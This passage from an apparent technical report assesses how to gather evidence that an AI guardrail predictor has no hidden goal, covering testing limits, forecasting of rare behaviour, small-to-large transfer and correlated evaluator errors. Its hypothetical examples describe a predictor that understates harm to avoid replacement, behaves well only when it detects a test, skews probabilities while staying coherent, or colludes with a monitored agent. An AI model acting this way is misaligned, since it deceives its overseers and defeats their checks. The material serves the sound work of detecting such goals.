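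Suppose an expert assigns a 50% probability to a system being perfect, 49% to it having a failure rate of 1 in 2,000, and 1% to higher rates. After 10,000 tests without a failure, confidence that the system is perfect rises above 99%. If the 49% were assigned to a failure rate of 1 in 100 million instead, that confidence would be only about 50.5%. Bishop and colleagues warn that a prior that is conservative for one measure may not be conservative for another.

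### When tests do not resemble use

If a bridge survives an overload, engineers can infer that it will carry normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails on particular combinations of events, so surviving unusually hard tests is weaker evidence about ordinary use than it is for a bridge. They add that nobody knows how to use tests in one environment to predict a program's reliability in another.

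The limits of testing matter more for a goal than for an ordinary fault, because a goal can depend on the situation. Suppose a predictor understates harm only when doing so would help keep it in use. In ordinary traffic, this affects 1 query in 100,000, so 4,603 tests drawn from that traffic have about a 95% chance of missing it. Then the company considers replacing the predictor, and for a week the predictor can help keep itself in use by understating harm on 1 query in 50. If it answers 1,000 queries that week, about 20 of the answers will understate harm. The test results were accurate for ordinary traffic, but they can't be used to estimate the error rate that week because the mix of queries changed.

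Testers who thought of this possibility could write questions about replacement. If the goal skewed the answers to 1 in 50 of them, 228 clean tests would rule it out at 99% confidence. Targeted tests are therefore much more efficient than random ones, but testers have to think of the right condition, and each condition needs its own tests.

A network might also recognise when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real interaction, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human baseline was 0.92. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than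 on ordinary chats.

Even imperfect recognition could make tests misleading. Suppose a network scores each query by how unlike a test it looks, and acts on its goal only when the score is above a high cutoff. Suppose also that the scores for tests and for real queries follow bell curves of equal width. At the 0.83 level, a cutoff exceeded by 1 in 1,000 tests would be exceeded by about 1 in 25 real queries, so the network would fail about 40 times as often in use as in testing. At the human level, it would fail about 135 times as often.

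These results concern general-purpose language models, and recognising a test does not give a model a reason to behave differently in it. A predictor that sees only one short question may have less information for recognising a test than a model that sees a whole transcript. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, networks can in theory have hidden behaviours that no efficient test can find.

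### Estimating rare behaviour without waiting for it

Testers can get more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the probability that each query would produce a bad output, even when the model's actual output was fine. They then extrapolated from the ten queries with the highest probabilities to predict what would happen with many more queries.

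The method relies on a regular pattern among the queries most likely to produce the behaviour. Suppose 1 query in 10 has at least a 10^−8 chance of producing it, and 1 in 100 has at least a 10^−6 chance. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. If it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold, 1 query in 100,000 will have at least about a 0.3% chance. A test of 1,000 queries could therefore be used to predict a failure that none of them produced.

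Jones and colleagues used this method to forecast the probability that the worst of 90,000 queries would elicit dangerous chemical or biological information, using only 900 queries. Of these forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their misuse settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

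They also forecast whether some system prompt would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying actions in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. They were off by 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had pushed that probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. Forecasts of how many prompts would push it above one half were typically off by a factor of about 11.

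Such forecasts are accurate enough to help decide where to test further, but not to certify that a failure is extremely rare. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that the test queries came from the same distribution as those in use. A forecast that relies on ten extreme queries is also sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test set.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) studied failures that appear when a model answers the same request many times. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

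Researchers used importance sampling to reduce the number of answers they had to draw. They altered the model's activations to make harmful outputs more common, then corrected for the change. If an output has a 1 in 10,000 chance in the original model and a 1 in 10 chance in the altered one, each appearance in the altered model counts as 1/1,000 of an appearance. About 50 harmful outputs in 500 samples then give the right estimate, 1 in 10,000. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing, but it works only if researchers already know what kind of bad output to look for and the altered model produces it in the same way as the original.

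A predictor that returns a fixed number for each question has no random answers to sample, so the uncertainty is about which questions would expose a goal. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, address this kind of problem by searching for rare cases in stages. They test a set of random prompts, keep those with the most extreme responses, generate more prompts like them and repeat. If one in ten of the prompts tested at each stage passes, then after five stages the
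 probability that a random prompt produces the final behaviour is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000, and finding it takes far fewer than 100,000 tests.

Eshra and colleagues estimated the probability of very long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. They also measured repetitive answers in the ten open-weight models. Their prompts were artificial strings of tokens, and they warn that the results are reference measures rather than estimates of how often such answers occur in use.

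For a predictor, researchers could apply this method to the paired questions described earlier, looking for ever larger gaps between the two answers. This would work if a goal produced many small gaps and a few large ones. But a goal that did nothing until a particular cue appeared would produce no small gaps to follow. Extrapolating from the largest gaps would also fail, because if a million questions all gave a gap of zero, the forecast would be zero even if the next question contained the cue.

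Methods that read the network's activations can estimate the probabilities of rarer outputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton posed the problem of estimating how often random inputs would make a model output one particular token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion, where ordinary sampling is infeasible. A similar method might estimate how often a predictor would give a harm estimate below 3%. But most such estimates are correct, so researchers would still need a way to identify those skewed by a goal.

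### How often a goal would have to show itself

Testing could add much more if researchers could justify a lower limit on how often a goal would cause test failures. If any goal strong enough to matter caused failures on at least a fraction r of the test questions, about 4.6/r tests without a failure would lower the probability of such a goal from 50% to 1%.

LawZero's restriction to harms that take many errors suggests one way to find such a limit. Suppose a harm requires at least 10,000 skewed answers in a deployment of 10 million queries. A goal that caused it would have to skew at least 1 answer in 1,000 on average, so 4,603 tests drawn evenly from the whole deployment, with no skewed answers, would rule it out at 99% confidence. But testing has to happen before deployment, and the skewed answers could all come late, in situations the tests didn't include. If one wrong answer were enough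 to cause the harm, the limit would be only 1 in 10 million.

Researchers could get another estimate by training many networks with planted goals, measuring how often each goal affects the answers, and checking whether any strong goal almost never affects them. However, training tends to remove skews that show up often on the training questions, so the goals that survive it may affect answers much less often than the planted ones do.

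Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a predictor has goals, with 8% for goals that would show up on 1 query in 1,000 and 2% for goals that would show up on 1 in a million. After 4,603 tests with no sign of goals, the chance falls to about 2.2%, nearly all of it from the rarer goals. After a million such tests, it falls to about 0.8%. If the reviewer instead had a sound argument that no goal strong enough to matter could show up so rarely, the first 4,603 tests would be enough to lower it to about 0.1%.

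## Whether results from small networks carry over to large ones

A predictor able to screen another AI system's actions would probably have many billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The most precise evidence that networks can follow Bayes' rule comes from networks with only a few million parameters.

One reason is the amount of computation needed to find the right answer. If a hidden situation has five possible states, updating the probability of each one after a new observation takes a few dozen multiplications. If the situation consists of 100 yes-or-no facts that affect one another, it can have 2^100 states, or about 10^30, which is too many for any computer to go through.

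It is also easier to trace how a small network reaches its answers. Hanna and Ameisen note in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) that open-source circuit research on models above 8 billion parameters is still rare. Their method relies on extra networks similar to the sparse autoencoders described earlier, and few such networks exist for large models.

Anyone who uses exact comparisons on small networks as evidence about a large predictor must also assume that the large one works in the same way.

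### Networks trained to imitate Bayes' rule

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced a training method in which a program draws a random task from a chosen prior, generates data from that task and hides one of the answers. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, learns to give probabilities for the hidden answer. After training on many such tasks, it can make predictions from a new set of data in a single pass.

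The loss on each question is −ln q, where q is the probability the network gave to the answer that turned out to be right. Müller and colleagues show that the average loss has two parts:

average loss = average distance from the exact prediction + average uncertainty of the exact prediction.

The distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two sets of probabilities agree. The second part does not depend on the network, so any reduction in the average loss brings the network's predictions closer to the exact posterior's.

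One test used Gaussian processes, a standard way of putting a prior on smooth curves. When their settings are fixed, a formula gives the exact prediction, and the network's averages and confidence intervals were almost indistinguishable from it. The network's loss was also very close to the best possible on sets of up to 2,000 examples, and got closer with more training.

### Bayesian wind tunnels

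*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) introduces "Bayesian wind tunnels", which are problems with a known posterior and far too many possibilities to memorise.

In one problem, the network sees pairs from a random one-to-one matching of 20 inputs to 20 outputs and has to predict the output for the next input. Each output it has not yet seen is equally likely. There are about 2.4 × 10^18 possible matchings, and training used 100,000 of them.

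Another problem uses a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. The network receives the system's probabilities and has to keep revising its estimate of the current state. Each sequence comes from a new five-state system.

The main measure is the difference in entropy between the network's forecast and the exact posterior. Entropy measures how uncertain a forecast is. For example, a 50% forecast for a coin toss has an entropy of one bit.

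| Problem | Parameters | Average entropy error |
|---|---|---|
| Matching inputs to outputs | 2.67 million | 0.003 bits |
| Hidden states, 20 steps as in training | 2.68 million | 0.000075 bits |
| Hidden states, 30 steps | 2.68 million | 0.0125 bits |
| Hidden states, 50 steps | 2.68 million | 0.029 bits |

These errors are very small. A simpler kind of network with about as many parameters was off by about 0.4 bits on the hidden-state problem. The transformer's error grew smoothly beyond 20 steps, which suggests that it had learned a rule for updating rather than a calculation for one fixed length. On a regression problem with continuous quantities, an 857,000-parameter transformer had an average KL divergence of 0.034 nats (about 0.05 bits).

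Matching entropy is a weaker test than matching probabilities. Forecasts of 3% and 97% have the same entropy, so a guardrail predictor that returned 3% for a 97% risk would pass the entropy test. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions. For the hidden-state problem, they report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance (the largest gap in the probability of any event) of 0.018. Both figures are small, but they can't both be right, because an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats implies an average distance of at most about 0.007.

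### Belief states inside the network

Researchers can also check whether the exact posterior appears in a network's activations. The belief state is the observer's current set of probabilities for the hidden states. For some hidden Markov models, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that a linear probe recovered this fractal from a small transformer trained only to predict the next symbol.

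In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same geometry in six ordinary language models with about 2 billion to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed for the study. At the best layer, probes recovered the belief state with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers then changed the activations over the last ten letters to represent a different belief state, and the model's predictions moved towards those the new state implied. Inserting a random belief state did not have this effect.

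On four representative problems, a 9-billion-parameter model predicted about as well as a formula that uses only the last 4 to 11 letters, although in most cases its activations contained enough information to do better. This gap between what the model represents and what it returns may come only from an imperfect final step, but a goal that skewed the answers would also produce one. Balcells and colleagues also selected problems that the models could already predict well, so their results may not hold for hidden Markov models in general.

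More natural text gives weaker results. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) had one language model write ordinary text while a program nudged it with one of eight hidden influences, switching between them at random. An observer with full access to the writing model could still calculate the exact posterior for the current influence. A 110-million-parameter network then learned from the text alone. A probe of that network identified the current influence 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the exact observer and 12.5% for guessing.

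The R² for the belief state was 0.49. It was still 0.41 for a network trained on text with the same influences but a different switching rule, so most of the match came from learning to recognise the influences rather than from learning the switching rule.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search for structures like belief states in a large pretrained model where nobody had planted any. Of 13 candidate groups of features, 3 passed the main test, and changing the activations supported the belief-state interpretation for only one. There was no known posterior to compare the groups with, so even that one is evidence of a structure like a belief state but not that its probabilities are right.

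### Where exact checks stop

In their second experiment, Müller and colleagues could no longer check their network against the exact prediction, because they let the settings of the Gaussian process vary, which removes the formula for that prediction. Their network had a lower loss than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster. But the loss includes the uncertainty of the exact prediction, which nobody could calculate without the formula.

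Suppose one network has an average loss of 1.30 and another has 1.25. The second is closer to the exact posterior by 0.05 nats. If the exact posterior's own loss is 1.25, the second network matches it, but if that loss is 1.00, the network is still 0.25 nats away.

In the earlier example of 20 understated harm estimates among 10,000 answers, the average loss would be only about 0.0009 nats above the minimum if the other answers were exact. Researchers who have the exact answers can find those 20 questions, but if they had only the loss, they would have to notice that tiny difference without knowing the minimum.

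The problems that researchers can check may also be the ones networks handle best. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) reports that it was harder for a transformer to match the Bayesian prediction when the problem had more dimensions and more possible sources of data. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a close match on a different statistical problem, but with only 2, 5 or 10 possible distributions behind the data, numbers chosen to keep the exact calculation easy.

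A guardrail question about a new program has far more possible explanations, so any network has to approximate. Several approximations might have almost the same average loss, and a goal could influence which one the network uses.

### Planning may need a larger network

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether language models plan for later words. They count it as planning only if an internal representation of the later word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an", but only because the next word is "accountant".

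Researchers tested models from the Qwen-3 family. The two smallest, with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, and the 4-billion and 8-billion models fell in between. When the researchers switched off the features for the planned word, correct uses of "an" became less likely. Strengthening those features where a model had failed made "an" more likely, even in the 4-billion and 8-billion models.

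The size at which planning appears depends on the task. Even the 14-billion-parameter model rarely prepared for a rhyme before reaching the end of a line of verse. The chess and Sokoban networks learned to plan because their games reward it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training creates little pressure to plan, since it always supplies the correct earlier words.

Whether planning develops smoothly as models grow depends on how researchers measure it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that in three model families, a probe could read more information about a later word in larger models. But only models of particular sizes and architectures had places where changing this information changed the output. Extrapolating from the probe results alone could have led to a wrong prediction about when a model would start using the information.

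Suppose that a predictor will learn to plan once it is large enough, and that the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the seven factors of ten from a million to ten trillion parameters. If researchers find no planning in networks up to a billion parameters, they rule out the first three. Three of the remaining four lie below a trillion, so the chance that a trillion-parameter predictor would plan is still 75%, down from 86% before the search.

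The last column below uses a 50% prior probability that there is no threshold in this range. Both columns assume that the search would have found any planning, which current methods cannot guarantee.

| No planning found up to | Chance of a threshold below a trillion | Same, if there may be no threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 86% | 43% |
| 1 billion | 75% | 27% |
| 10 billion | 67% | 20% |
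| 100 billion | 50% | 11% |

Although these are not the chances that the predictor has a goal, a network that can plan could pursue one more flexibly. Clean results from small networks provide little evidence about this possibility unless there is a reason to expect no threshold at larger sizes.

### What a larger network may know about itself

A network trained only on number matchings has no information about developers, guardrails or safety tests, but a large predictor trained on scientific papers and other records could learn how people test and use systems like itself. The earlier results on general-purpose models showed that some networks can often tell a test from real use.

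A small network's accuracy is no evidence about what a network would do if it knew it was being tested. Researchers could add documents about testing to the small network's training data, but it might be too limited to connect them with its own situation. If it then behaved well, researchers couldn't tell whether it had no reason to behave differently or just hadn't made that connection.

### The case for transfer

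The exact posterior gives the lowest loss at every network size, which is the best theoretical reason to expect larger networks to behave like small ones. A larger network can usually represent a closer approximation to it, so if training finds that approximation, the errors should shrink. A second reason is that developers tend to use the same basic architecture at every size.

*Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) tested this with networks of up to 316 million parameters. Each network received pairs of numbers from 0 to 15 and had to determine whether a simple rule connected them. In one problem, half of the sequences used a rule that moves every number the same distance around a circle, and the rest used a random matching. After three pairs that fit such a rule, the exact posterior probability of the rule is 99.5%.

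In a second version, the symbols for the numbers changed in every sequence, and a key at the start explained their order. A third problem used a rule that multiplies and then adds. The average entropy errors, in bits, were:

| Problem | 2.8 million parameters | 25 million | 152 million | 316 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed numbers | 0.12 | 0.008 | 0.005 | – |
| Changing symbols | 1.28 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.17 |
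| Multiply and add | 1.11 | 1.12 | – | – |

Increasing network size helped a lot on the first problem and hardly at all on the other two. On the problem with changing symbols, a network trained only to read the key did so perfectly, but one trained to read the key and then add was right only 18.6% of the time. A predictor could similarly pass separate tests of two skills and fail when a question needs both. Dalal and colleagues did not test the third problem with the training changes that had helped on the first, so larger networks might still learn it.

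Small networks can also succeed almost completely. For rules that swap numbers in pairs (if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3), the 2.8-million-parameter network's error was about 0.01 bits, even when the symbols changed.

Even the improving trend in the first row would have been hard to extrapolate. Extending a straight line through the first two results, on logarithmic scales, gives an error of about 0.0009 bits at 152 million parameters, but the measured error was nearly six times as large. Differences in training can also matter more than differences in size. In a separate, longer run, a 25-million-parameter network still had an error of 0.097 bits after 436,000 training steps, about 12 times the figure in the table. Agarwal and colleagues report errors of 0.000075 and 0.049 bits for two transformers of nearly the same size on the hidden-state problem.

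Larger models also show some signs of similar internal structure. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) looked for the patterns seen in the wind tunnels in language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In the smallest, a single direction accounted for about 81% of the variation in one set of activations on mathematical text, but only 12% to 25% on mixed text. One sign of narrowing attention was much weaker in a model with about a billion parameters than in the smallest, a difference the paper links to a different attention design. These similarities suggest a shared mechanism, but they don't show how accurate a model's probabilities are.

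### Known answers inside larger questions

Researchers can check a large network directly by giving it a problem with a known answer. Dalal and colleagues did this with five commercial language models, using the number-swapping problem. The models generally became more confident as evidence for the rule accumulated, but their entropy errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits, compared with 0.011 for the small network trained on the task.

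The comparison is rough because the researchers could see only a few of each model's probabilities or had to estimate them from 20 samples. None of the models had trained specifically on this problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the smallest entropy error, but its estimates of whether the rule applied were off by 0.50 on average, which is further evidence that entropy alone is a poor test.

For a guardrail predictor, the problem could be part of a realistic question. Suppose a script will overwrite the only backup if a drive is faulty. One drive in ten is faulty, and a diagnostic flags 80% of faulty drives and 10% of sound ones. It flags this drive. The exact probability of losing the backup is

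(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08/0.17, or about 47%.

Researchers could use this question in a paired test like those described earlier, with one version adding that the company will replace the predictor if its estimate is above 40%. The correct answer is 47% in both versions. If the predictor answered 20% only in the version with the added statement, that would be strong evidence of a goal, while answering 20% in both would suggest an ordinary mistake.

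This approach extends exact checking to large networks and to questions about harm, but it works only when the question states all the relevant probabilities. A guardrail usually has to estimate what a script might do without being given those probabilities. The network might use one method for problems with stated numbers and another for everything else. To rule this out, researchers could replace the stated numbers one at a time with evidence that supports nearly the same values, and check whether the answers change gradually.

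### Predictions registered before training

The most direct test would be to predict the behaviour of a larger network before anyone trains it. Researchers could train several networks at each of four sizes, from 10 million to 10 billion parameters, using the same method and kinds of data. They would then publish predictions for a 100-billion-parameter network, along with the tests and the rules for scoring them.

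For inference, the researchers would predict the error on each type of embedded problem, with a 90% range. They should include problems on which size has not helped. They should also predict how far the answers will differ between paired versions with different consequences. If the method of extrapolation works, about 18 out of 20 such ranges should contain the result. If only 10 do, the smaller networks are a poor guide to the larger one. All 20 results would come from the same network, so the predictions might go wrong together, and the researchers should repeat the exercise at more than one size.

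Predicting that a larger network will show no planning is a weak test. In the example above, suppose researchers have found no planning up to a billion parameters and predict none at 10 billion. Even if a threshold lies ahead, the prediction has a 75% chance of coming true, so a success would multiply the odds that there is no threshold by only 1/0.75, or 1.33.

Predicting the model size at which planning will appear would be more informative. In the Qwen-3 models, features for the planned word already had some effect at 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, before the behaviour became reliable at 14 billion. Researchers could use early signs like these to predict that size in a different model family, on a task known to reward planning. If several of these predictions were right, the absence of the same signs in smaller versions of a predictor would be much better evidence that the next size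 up will not plan.

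## Whether the checks share blind spots

Registered predictions could show that a check works equally well on small and large networks, but the check might still share a blind spot with others, meaning a kind of goal that they would all miss for the same reason. Clean results from all of these checks would then be hardly better evidence against that kind of goal than a clean result from one.

### Five assumptions behind the evidence

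The table shows which lines of evidence depend on each of five assumptions. The entries are judgements based on how each check works, since nobody has measured these dependencies.

| | One definition of a goal | Test questions like those met in use | A benign posterior | A goal expressible in readable features | No recognition of testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
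| Exact comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Coherence tests | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inspection | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Architecture | Partly | No | Yes | No | No |

Inspection depends on the definition of a goal because researchers have to decide what their detector should look for. Exact comparison depends on it because someone has to choose which stakes the test problems mention. The definition doesn't affect whether a network keeps memory, but it affects which goals reviewers consider when they ask whether a goal could operate without memory. Coherence tests look for contradictions whatever their cause, and LawZero's theorem concerns harm, so neither needs the definition.

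Exact comparison, coherence tests and most inspection methods record what the network does on questions the team chose. All three would miss a goal that affects only the network's answers to unfamiliar questions. The training argument has a milder form of this problem, because developers observe the loss only on the questions they sampled. Reviewers can check the architecture by reading the code, so that check does not depend on the choice of questions.

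All five lines of evidence depend at least partly on the posterior being benign. Training pushes the network towards the posterior, and exact comparison uses it as the standard. Even a malign posterior is coherent, and a network can return its probabilities without memory or tools. Inspection might reveal the outside agents that the malign-prior argument describes, but researchers would probably mistake them for ordinary agents that the network was modelling.

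Of the five lines of evidence, only inspection depends on the goal appearing in features that people can read. If the goal is spread too thinly through the activations, probes and sparse dictionaries may both miss it, but the other four lines are unaffected.

A network that recognises a test can give accurate and coherent answers until the test is over. It probably has less control over its activations, but a goal inactive during the test may leave little for an inspection to find. The theorem and the code review don't rely on how the network behaves when tested, but using red-teaming to estimate R_shell, the share of dangerous networks at initialization, would bring that reliance back.

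Exact comparison and coherence tests share three assumptions, so a team that counts them as independent evidence will probably overstate its case. Evidence from training and architecture has much less in common with either, apart from the posterior.

### A bias that obeys every law of probability

Coherence tests also have a blind spot of their own. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of working, and a trial of it is under way. A predictor with the goal of getting the drug sold could take the correct probability of each possible world, double it if the drug works in that world, and divide by the new total:

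| Possible world | Correct probability | After doubling | Predictor's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works, trial succeeds | 25% | 50% | 38.5% |
| Drug works, trial fails | 5% | 10% | 7.7% |
| Drug does not work, trial succeeds | 15% | 15% | 11.5% |
| Drug does not work, trial fails | 55% | 55% | 42.3% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **130%** | **100%** |

The predictor now gives the drug a 46% chance of working. In general, if the correct probability of the favoured outcome is p and the factor is k, the answer becomes

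kp ÷ [1 + (k − 1)p].

Every answer is still a sum over the same worlds, whose probabilities are positive and add up to one, so the answers obey every law of probability. New evidence doesn't expose the bias either. If the trial succeeds, the correct probability that the drug works rises to 62.5%, while the predictor's rises to 76.9%, which is what Bayes' rule gives from its own earlier answers. Its answers are exactly the posterior of someone who started with twice the correct odds that the drug works, so coherence alone cannot distinguish this bias from an unusual prior.

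A guardrail predictor could use the same method to understate harm. Multiplying the worlds without harm by about 14 turns a 30% harm estimate into 3%.

Coherence tests can still catch a goal that distorts one answer without adjusting the related ones. Suppose the predictor changed only its answer about the drug, giving a 46% chance that the drug works, and left the chance of a successful trial at the correct 40%. It would also give the trial an 83% chance of success if the drug works and a 21% chance if it doesn't. Combined with the 46%, those figures imply a 50% chance of success, which conflicts with the 40% it gave.

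A bias that didn't depend on how people would use the answer would be like the oversensitive smoke detector's, and would not count as a goal. If the predictor added the bias only when people would act on its answer, a paired test could catch it, because the predictor would give 30% in one version of the question and 46% in the other on the same evidence. Each set of answers would be coherent on its own.

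Comparing the predictor's answers with the exact posterior would also catch the bias, if the test problem was about the drug and stated the relevant probabilities. But if the posterior already favoured the drug, the predictor would pass both checks. This could happen in the way the malign-prior argument describes or, more simply, because the drug's maker supplied misleading data.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

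Software engineers have studied shared failures directly. Some critical systems run several separately written versions of a program and use the answer that the majority give. The usual calculation of these systems' reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

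Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Researchers then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th version.

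Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the cases. If the programs had failed independently, more than one would have failed on about 126 of the million cases. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

Four of the programmers had made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because the program compares numbers with limited precision. About half of all the faults appeared in at least two programs. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities, so separating the programmers had not prevented shared faults.

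Knight and Leveson caution that the experiment covered one application and that the programs were short. Most of the programmers also had less than a year of work experience outside their degrees. The experiment shows that calculations that assume the versions fail independently can greatly overstate their reliability, but it doesn't show that multiple versions are useless.

### Why separate checks can fail together

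Checks can fail together even if nobody makes the same mistake. In their model, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that it is enough for some inputs to be harder than others. For each input, let θ be the proportion of programs, out of all those that programmers might write, that would fail on it. Two programs chosen at random would both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaging over the inputs gives

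P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the probability that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally hard, so in practice joint failures will be more common than the first term implies, even if the programmers never meet.

The same reasoning applies to searches for a goal, except that kinds of goal replace inputs. Suppose half of all goals are easy to find, and each search misses 1% of them. The other half are hard to find, and each search misses 19% of them. Each search then misses 10% of goals overall. If two searches were independent, 1% of goals would be missed by both, but the actual figure would be 1.8%.

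Two searches that use different methods can have fewer misses in common than they would if their failures were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) describes an extension of the model in which teams have to use different development methods. The covariance between the two methods' failure rates then replaces the variance, and it is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. If the second search missed 19% of the goals that were easy for the first and 1% of the hard ones, both would miss only 0.19% of all goals.

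AuditBench contains examples of both patterns. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models had a hidden bias against AI regulation, which the investigating agent found in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 runs, and an activation oracle raised it to 14. Tools that read the model's internals didn't help the agent find another behaviour, giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The agent found that behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it used a tool that had the model write the user's side of conversations.

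However, some models were hard for nearly every tool. When the researchers had planted the behaviour with example conversations and used their stronger training against confessing, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Using more of these tools to audit such a model would probably help little.

### A comparison of alignment techniques

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked a similar question about methods for making AI safe. They compared seven techniques with seven failure modes, which are conditions under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. The techniques included training on human feedback, having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and the Scientist AI. Dung and Mai assessed each combination by reasoning from the existing literature. Their assessments of the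 Scientist AI were:

| Condition | Is it a failure mode? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Yes | The system would probably be much less capable than its competitors for the foreseeable future. |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Unclear | Agency might emerge anyway, and a system without it could still manipulate people. |
| Deception emerges early in training | No | Deception arguably requires agency. |
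| AI systems collude | Unclear | A guardrail might collude with the agent it monitors, unless removing agency prevents this. |
| Narrow training produces broad misbehaviour | No | The system doesn't use the usual training process. |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing one | No | The method doesn't rely on judging answers. |
| Training for good behaviour generalises dangerously | No | The method doesn't rely on such training. |

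Training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having a weaker system supervise a stronger one share most of their failure modes. Dangerous generalisation affects all seven techniques except the Scientist AI. The paper also counts extreme capabilities as a failure mode, and its text is less favourable on this point than its table.

This is some reason to think the Scientist AI would fail in different circumstances from the usual methods. But the entry on deception assumes that the design succeeds in removing agency. That is close to assuming that the predictor has no goals, so a safety case can't use the entry as evidence that a particular network has none.

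Dung and Mai also treat each failure mode as either present or absent, so their comparison doesn't estimate how often two techniques would fail together. They call their analysis exploratory and their list of failure modes incomplete. They compared ways of building safe systems rather than ways of checking finished ones.

### Measured correlations between AI evaluators

Language models now do much of the checking of other models. In AuditBench, for example, one model investigated and another judged whether the first model's guesses were right. If similar models carry out several checks, they may make the same mistakes.

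Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for AI judges that choose the better of two responses. They made ten judges from five open-weight models by giving each model two styles of prompt. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

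n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × average correlation] = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5.

This describes how precisely the judges can estimate an average error rate, not how accurate their majority vote will be.

More capable judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and pairs made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that errors become more similar as capability increases.

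Choosing judges from different developers may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different developers, compared with 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer.

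Mixing strong and weak judges helped more, because the errors of leading models had a correlation of only 0.07 with those of the smaller ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of just GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

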